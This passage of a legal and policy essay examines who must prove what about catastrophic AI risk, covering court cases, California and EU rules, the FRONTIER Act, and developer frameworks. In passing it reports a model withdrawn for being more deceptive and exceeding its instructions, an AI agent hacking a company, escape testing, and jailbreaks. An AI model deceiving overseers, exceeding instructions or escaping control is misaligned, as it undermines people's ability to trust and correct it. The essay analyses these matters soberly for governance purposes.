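Even a well-supported risk may not give anyone standing to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert put the lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000, enough to expect two to four cases among the group's nearly 500,000 members. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical argument in a case about forests and required the group to identify particular members who faced harm. Mank (2010) expected the ruling to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, and has argued that a "realistic threat" of harm should be enough for standing.

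A plaintiff with standing still needs a court order, called an injunction, to stop the activity. To get one before trial, she must normally show that she is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

This rule works badly for catastrophes. If an experiment had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the harm wouldn't be "likely" in the ordinary sense, although the earlier cost formula would clearly justify stopping the experiment. Johnson wrote that the usual analysis "begins to unravel" here. Ignoring probability would also work badly, because the mere possibility of unlimited harm would then be reason enough to stop everything. The German approach avoids both problems by lowering the probability threshold as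 the harm grows, but first requiring a coherent account of how the harm would happen.

### Extinction in the courtroom

Judges have heard claims that AI could kill everyone, but so far only in cases about something else. In February 2025, members of a group called Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. A judge quashed her subpoena for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

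In California, a defendant must prove necessity by a preponderance of the evidence. Kaufmyn would have had to prove that she reasonably believed she was preventing a disaster, but not that AI will cause one. She would also have had to show that there was an emergency and that she had no adequate legal alternative. Protesters usually fail on the last two points, since they can vote, lobby or, as the police told this group, move a few feet to the public pavement.

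Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, testified for her, but the jury convicted her on all four charges. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Criminal juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the jurors doubted the danger or thought it didn't justify the blockade.

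Russell also testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Before the trial, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his estimate that advanced AI posed an existential risk of 1% to 3% a year for ten years. Those annual rates amount to a risk of about 10% to 26% over the decade. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer called the estimate unscientific and said it might make jurors fear for their families.

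Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify but barred discussion of extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)). Jurors still heard Russell describe smaller dangers such as discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation. The restriction makes sense in a dispute over a charity's promises, and it doesn't mean she found the risk imaginary. The jury didn't decide the charity question either, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

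### When the developer says it is dangerous

CERN always said the LHC was safe, whereas AI developers have said their own field is dangerous. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

American evidence rules let an opponent use a company's own statements against it, even if they don't meet the requirements for expert testimony. Such statements would help a plaintiff show that her fear isn't just imagined, but not how likely the disaster is. Johnson's question about motives also still applies, since a developer may exaggerate the danger to make its product sound powerful or to encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. Internal test results would be much better evidence than an interview.

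A plaintiff suing over AI might also get past some of the obstacles that stopped Wagner. She could sue an American developer that controls its own model, so a court order would have an effect. In Germany, her warning could rest on published research and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The Constitutional Court distinguished the LHC from nuclear power because everyone agreed that radioactivity was deadly and disputed only whether engineers could control it. AI falls between the two, since developers accept that a catastrophe is possible but disagree about how likely it is.

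AI developers also lack a natural record like the one behind CERN's best defence, which was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without harm. Nothing comparable to a frontier model has occurred in nature.

The American rule on injunctions would remain a serious obstacle, because even a judge who accepted Russell's highest figure would see only a 3% chance of disaster in the coming year, which is far from "likely". A company that an AI agent had already hacked would have a better case, because it could prove an injury and ask the court to prevent another. It wouldn't need to mention extinction to win, and its lawyers might avoid the subject after the Musk trial.

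## Who must prove what about frontier AI today?

Wagner and Kaufmyn had to raise their fears under laws written for other purposes. Some laws and bills now address AI specifically, and the largest developers have also written their own rules. Few of these specify a standard of proof, so readers usually have to infer it from who must act and what happens to a model when nobody is sure whether it is safe.

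### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July 2024 draft required developers to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that they wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill specified only that this didn't mean "full certainty or practical certainty", which ruled out the strictest readings but set no minimum. California also lacked the detailed technical rules that give the phrase meaning in nuclear regulation.

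In August 2024, after criticism from developers including Anthropic, the bill's sponsors replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also cut back the state's power to sue before a model had done any harm. The legislature passed this version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Reasonable assurance concerns how sure the developer must be, while reasonable care is a standard of conduct. Suppose a developer runs every test its competitors run, hires good outside experts, and still can't tell whether its model would help someone make a virus. It doesn't have reasonable assurance, so it couldn't release the model under that standard, but it may well have taken reasonable care, which would be enough under the other. In court, the state would have to prove that the developer was careless, presumably by a preponderance of the evidence. The amendment therefore probably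 allowed the release of most doubtful models that the earlier standard would have held back, although a court might have decided that a careful company wouldn't release a model it understood so poorly.

### What the state laws require

SB 53, California's replacement for SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents. The law doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. To win a penalty, the state has to prove that the developer broke one of these duties.

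The law does set a standard of proof for whistleblowers' lawsuits. If an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A California developer therefore needs stronger proof to defend such a dismissal than to release the model she warned about.

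New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed this ban. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. A federal bill would partly override all three laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

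Because California can punish a developer under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for the developer than a strict one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Breaking one of those extra promises might not break the law, though SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

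### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high-impact capabilities", and applies stricter rules. The developer can try to rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission isn't persuaded, the stricter rules stay in place. This is a presumption of Morgan's kind, because the developer has to persuade the Commission, not just produce evidence.

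The rule for releasing a model comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. A developer that signs it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Doubt therefore counts against release, but the developer chooses the criteria, decides whether it has met them, and then reports to the Commission. The Commission can demand better safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", so at that point it must provide evidence of danger.

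### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk, "foreseeable and material", that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would need to show only a risk of such harm, but the bill doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as material.

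The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It takes effect at once and lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
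4. The developer can challenge a final order in court, where the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

"Adequate evidence" isn't one of the five usual standards, and the bill's definitions don't cover it. American procurement rules let the government suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence", meaning enough information to support a "reasonable belief". The D.C. Circuit compared that standard to probable cause in 1972. Judges in the surveys put probable cause at 45% to 50%, so on this reading the Secretary could win with evidence slightly short of a preponderance. A developer would argue for a preponderance, which is the usual standard in formal agency hearings.

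The choice between these two readings probably matters less than who runs the hearing. The Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints presides, so the department that issued the order also decides whether it has met its burden.

The bill omits two requirements that have defeated regulators and plaintiffs elsewhere. The Secretary doesn't have to rule out milder measures before acting, as the EPA had to when it tried to ban asbestos. And if a developer ignores an order, the government can get an injunction without showing irreparable harm.

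Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test similar to the earlier cost formula. Suppose a model is worth $60 billion a year to its users and has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the verifier could approve the model. Yet a 10% chance of that much damage is surely material, so the Secretary could suspend the same model if the danger were imminent.

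The bill uses the clear and convincing evidence standard to protect verifiers. A person injured by a model can sue the verifier that approved it only for wilful misconduct, and must prove the misconduct to that standard. A verifier that was only careless might lose its licence but wouldn't have to pay damages.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different division of the burdens in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, and show the unredacted report to an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act if:

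- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator wasn't independent or qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

All but the last of these concern missing or inadequate evidence, so the developer in effect bears the burden of production. The framework states no standard of proof. One of its optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own risk assessment, so if the developer and its evaluator both judged the risk to be modest, the agency couldn't intervene even if its own scientists were alarmed.

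The framework also sets a useful test for risk reports, which is that someone who reads the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything. A developer that published only its most flattering results would fail this test.

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but no agency could suspend one itself. The danger would have to be imminent and about as severe as under the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the bill an early, private draft, and published accounts don't mention a standard of proof. *Carrera* suggests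 that if the bill sets none, the department would have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

Both bills put the burden of persuasion on the government, but they differ on whether the model stays in use during the dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be kept switched off while the evidence is sorted out. Under Anthropic's draft, it would stay in use until a judge ruled, unless the judge could issue a temporary order, which the June framework had suggested for imminent risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

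### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had already faced an order issued without a judge. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it shut off both models worldwide. The government let a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the shutdown to 12 June and the return of access to 1 July.

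The public evidence for the order was thin. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*, a law firm's critical account, attributes the order to a "jailbreak claim" (a claim that someone had got around a model's safeguards) and says there was no formal process. A jailbreak shows that safeguards can fail, but if testers can jailbreak nearly every frontier model, it is weak evidence that this one was more dangerous than its rivals. Just Security, a law and policy site, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Lawfare argued that the case for a blanket ban depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked, and doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export".

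No court examined these doubts, because Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, since the export-control statute exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that the department exceeded its powers. In practice, Anthropic's models stayed offline until the company satisfied the government, which had not stated what standard it had to meet.

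The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the procedure it sets out. A future administration might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers' own policies put the burden of proof on the developer more often than the laws do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability to have them during development as well.

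OpenAI has applied the High level to models it hadn't shown to be that capable. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules and paused much of the work on Astra until its systems complied. It classed Astra as Critical in September.

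Under this approach, OpenAI treats a model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. By the earlier cost formula, this makes sense when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent.

But "cannot rule out" is a standard only for judging the model's abilities. OpenAI must then decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework sets no standard of proof for that decision. A company could therefore class a model as dangerous on slight evidence, then release it on equally slight evidence that the safeguards work.

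OpenAI's rule for security alerts is clearer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose 1 in 50 of the alerts that staff can't resolve in time is real. Pausing is the right choice if a missed violation does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless pause, which seems likely when the model may be breaking into someone else's computers.

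### Vetoes over training

In late September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A team would have to submit a structured safety case before a frontier training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run.

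Giving each reviewer a veto raises the standard of proof, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose each of three reviewers would approve 30% of unsafe runs and 90% of safe ones. If they judge independently, all three would approve only 2.7% of the unsafe runs, but also just 73% of the safe ones. The protection is weaker if they all rely on the same document, since one misleading paragraph could fool all three.

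The guidelines don't cover releasing a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the company can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model also needs to pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work and again before its public release.

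The reviewers sometimes refuse to approve a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Because OpenAI had found specific faults, this isn't a clear example of a developer holding back a model because of doubt. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, notes that Altman presented the cancellation as a normal business decision, made because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

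| Regime | Who must prove what | How certainly | To whom | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 draft | Developer: no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Itself, then the state | Hold back |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | State: the developer was careless | Preponderance, by default | A court | Release |
| California's SB 53 | State: the developer broke a duty to publish, report or follow its framework | Preponderance, by default | A court | Release |
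| EU Code of Practice | Developer: the risks are acceptable | Its own criteria, plus a safety margin | Itself, with a report to the Commission | Hold back |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department: imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" | Its own hearing officer, then a deferential court | Hold back for up to 45 days, then release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department: imminent catastrophic risk | Probably preponderance | A federal judge | Release |
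| June 2026 export order | In practice, Anthropic: it has dealt with the government's concerns | Not stated | Commerce Department | Hold back |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Training team: the run is safe enough | Every reviewer must agree | Its own managers | Hold back |

In most of these regimes, doubt about a model's safety is enough to hold it back only when the developer judges its own evidence. When an outsider decides, the government usually has to prove that the model is dangerous.

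### Thresholds for every developer

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies proposed rules for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it can reliably monitor what the model is doing.

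They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better, but a lower score doesn't always mean a more capable model, because companies divide text into pieces of different sizes and smaller pieces are easier to predict. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

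*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, is more specific about enforcement. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants a law to stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable models unless they meet matching safety standards. This goes further than Anthropic's October draft, which required the government to show an imminent danger. Under the November principle, a developer that couldn't show it met the standards would have to wait even if nobody had found any danger.

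Amodei also proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor. No one has to prove anything under a fixed delay, which avoids arguments over evidence but holds up safe models as long as dangerous ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

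Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) compare two kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold states what likelihood of a given harm is too high. They think risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

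Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt one. If only one model were available, this limit would allow it to raise each group's chance of success by no more than 5 in a million. No trial with volunteers could measure such a small change. Experts would have to translate the limit into a capability threshold that can be tested, such as whether the model can guide a novice through the hardest laboratory step. A reviewer could be sure that a model had stayed below the threshold and still be unsure about the risk, because the experts might have chosen the wrong threshold.

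Koessler and her co-authors think regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds. This seems correct, because a developer bears only part of the risk.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

The basic argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they choose to build the models and hold most of the evidence. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both before developing it and before deploying it. If they can't, it is hard to see why the public should accept the risk.

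Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal, but no regime in the table requires certainty. A developer can also make a smaller claim. It might be able to show that a model without internet access, which 200 vetted companies use through the developer's own servers, is unlikely to cause a disaster this year. A developer can't limit its claim this way once it publishes the weights, so anyone who objects that no general-purpose model can be proven safe is conceding that nobody can show such a release to be safe.

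A developer may also appear to meet the burden without doing so. Feakins and colleagues argue that failing to find problems isn't an argument for safety. A developer who says "We tried to make the model escape and it didn't" has only described a search. To argue for safety, the developer would have to identify the ways the model could escape, explain what blocks each one, and give evidence that the barriers work. A search that finds nothing is still some evidence of safety if the testers were likely to find a problem, as the earlier calculations showed.

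A more practical objection is that careful companies will lose to careless ones. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". The benefit to the public can also be small if a company acts alone. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. That chance falls only to 7.8% if one company stops entirely, but to 4.9% if a law makes all five halve their risk.

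This is a good argument for a common rule, and OpenAI also supports one. Its *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national requirements. A national law wouldn't bind foreign developers, which is partly why Amodei also wants tighter limits on exporting chips to China. Others think a burden of proof is too weak even if it covers every company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a ban on AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Under such a ban, better evidence from developers would allow a release only if it showed that humans could control the model.

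The last objection is that safety cases can become paperwork, as the Nimrod's did. The usual remedy is outside evaluation, but that doesn't solve the problem if the developer can choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each independently have a 30% chance of approving an unsafe model. If the developer can ask all three and needs only one approval, the model gets through about 66% of the time, compared with 2.7% if all three must approve it. In its framework, Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

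Evaluators also need to see more than the finished document. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, which will get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training didn't encourage models to work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, and readers can draw an adverse inference.
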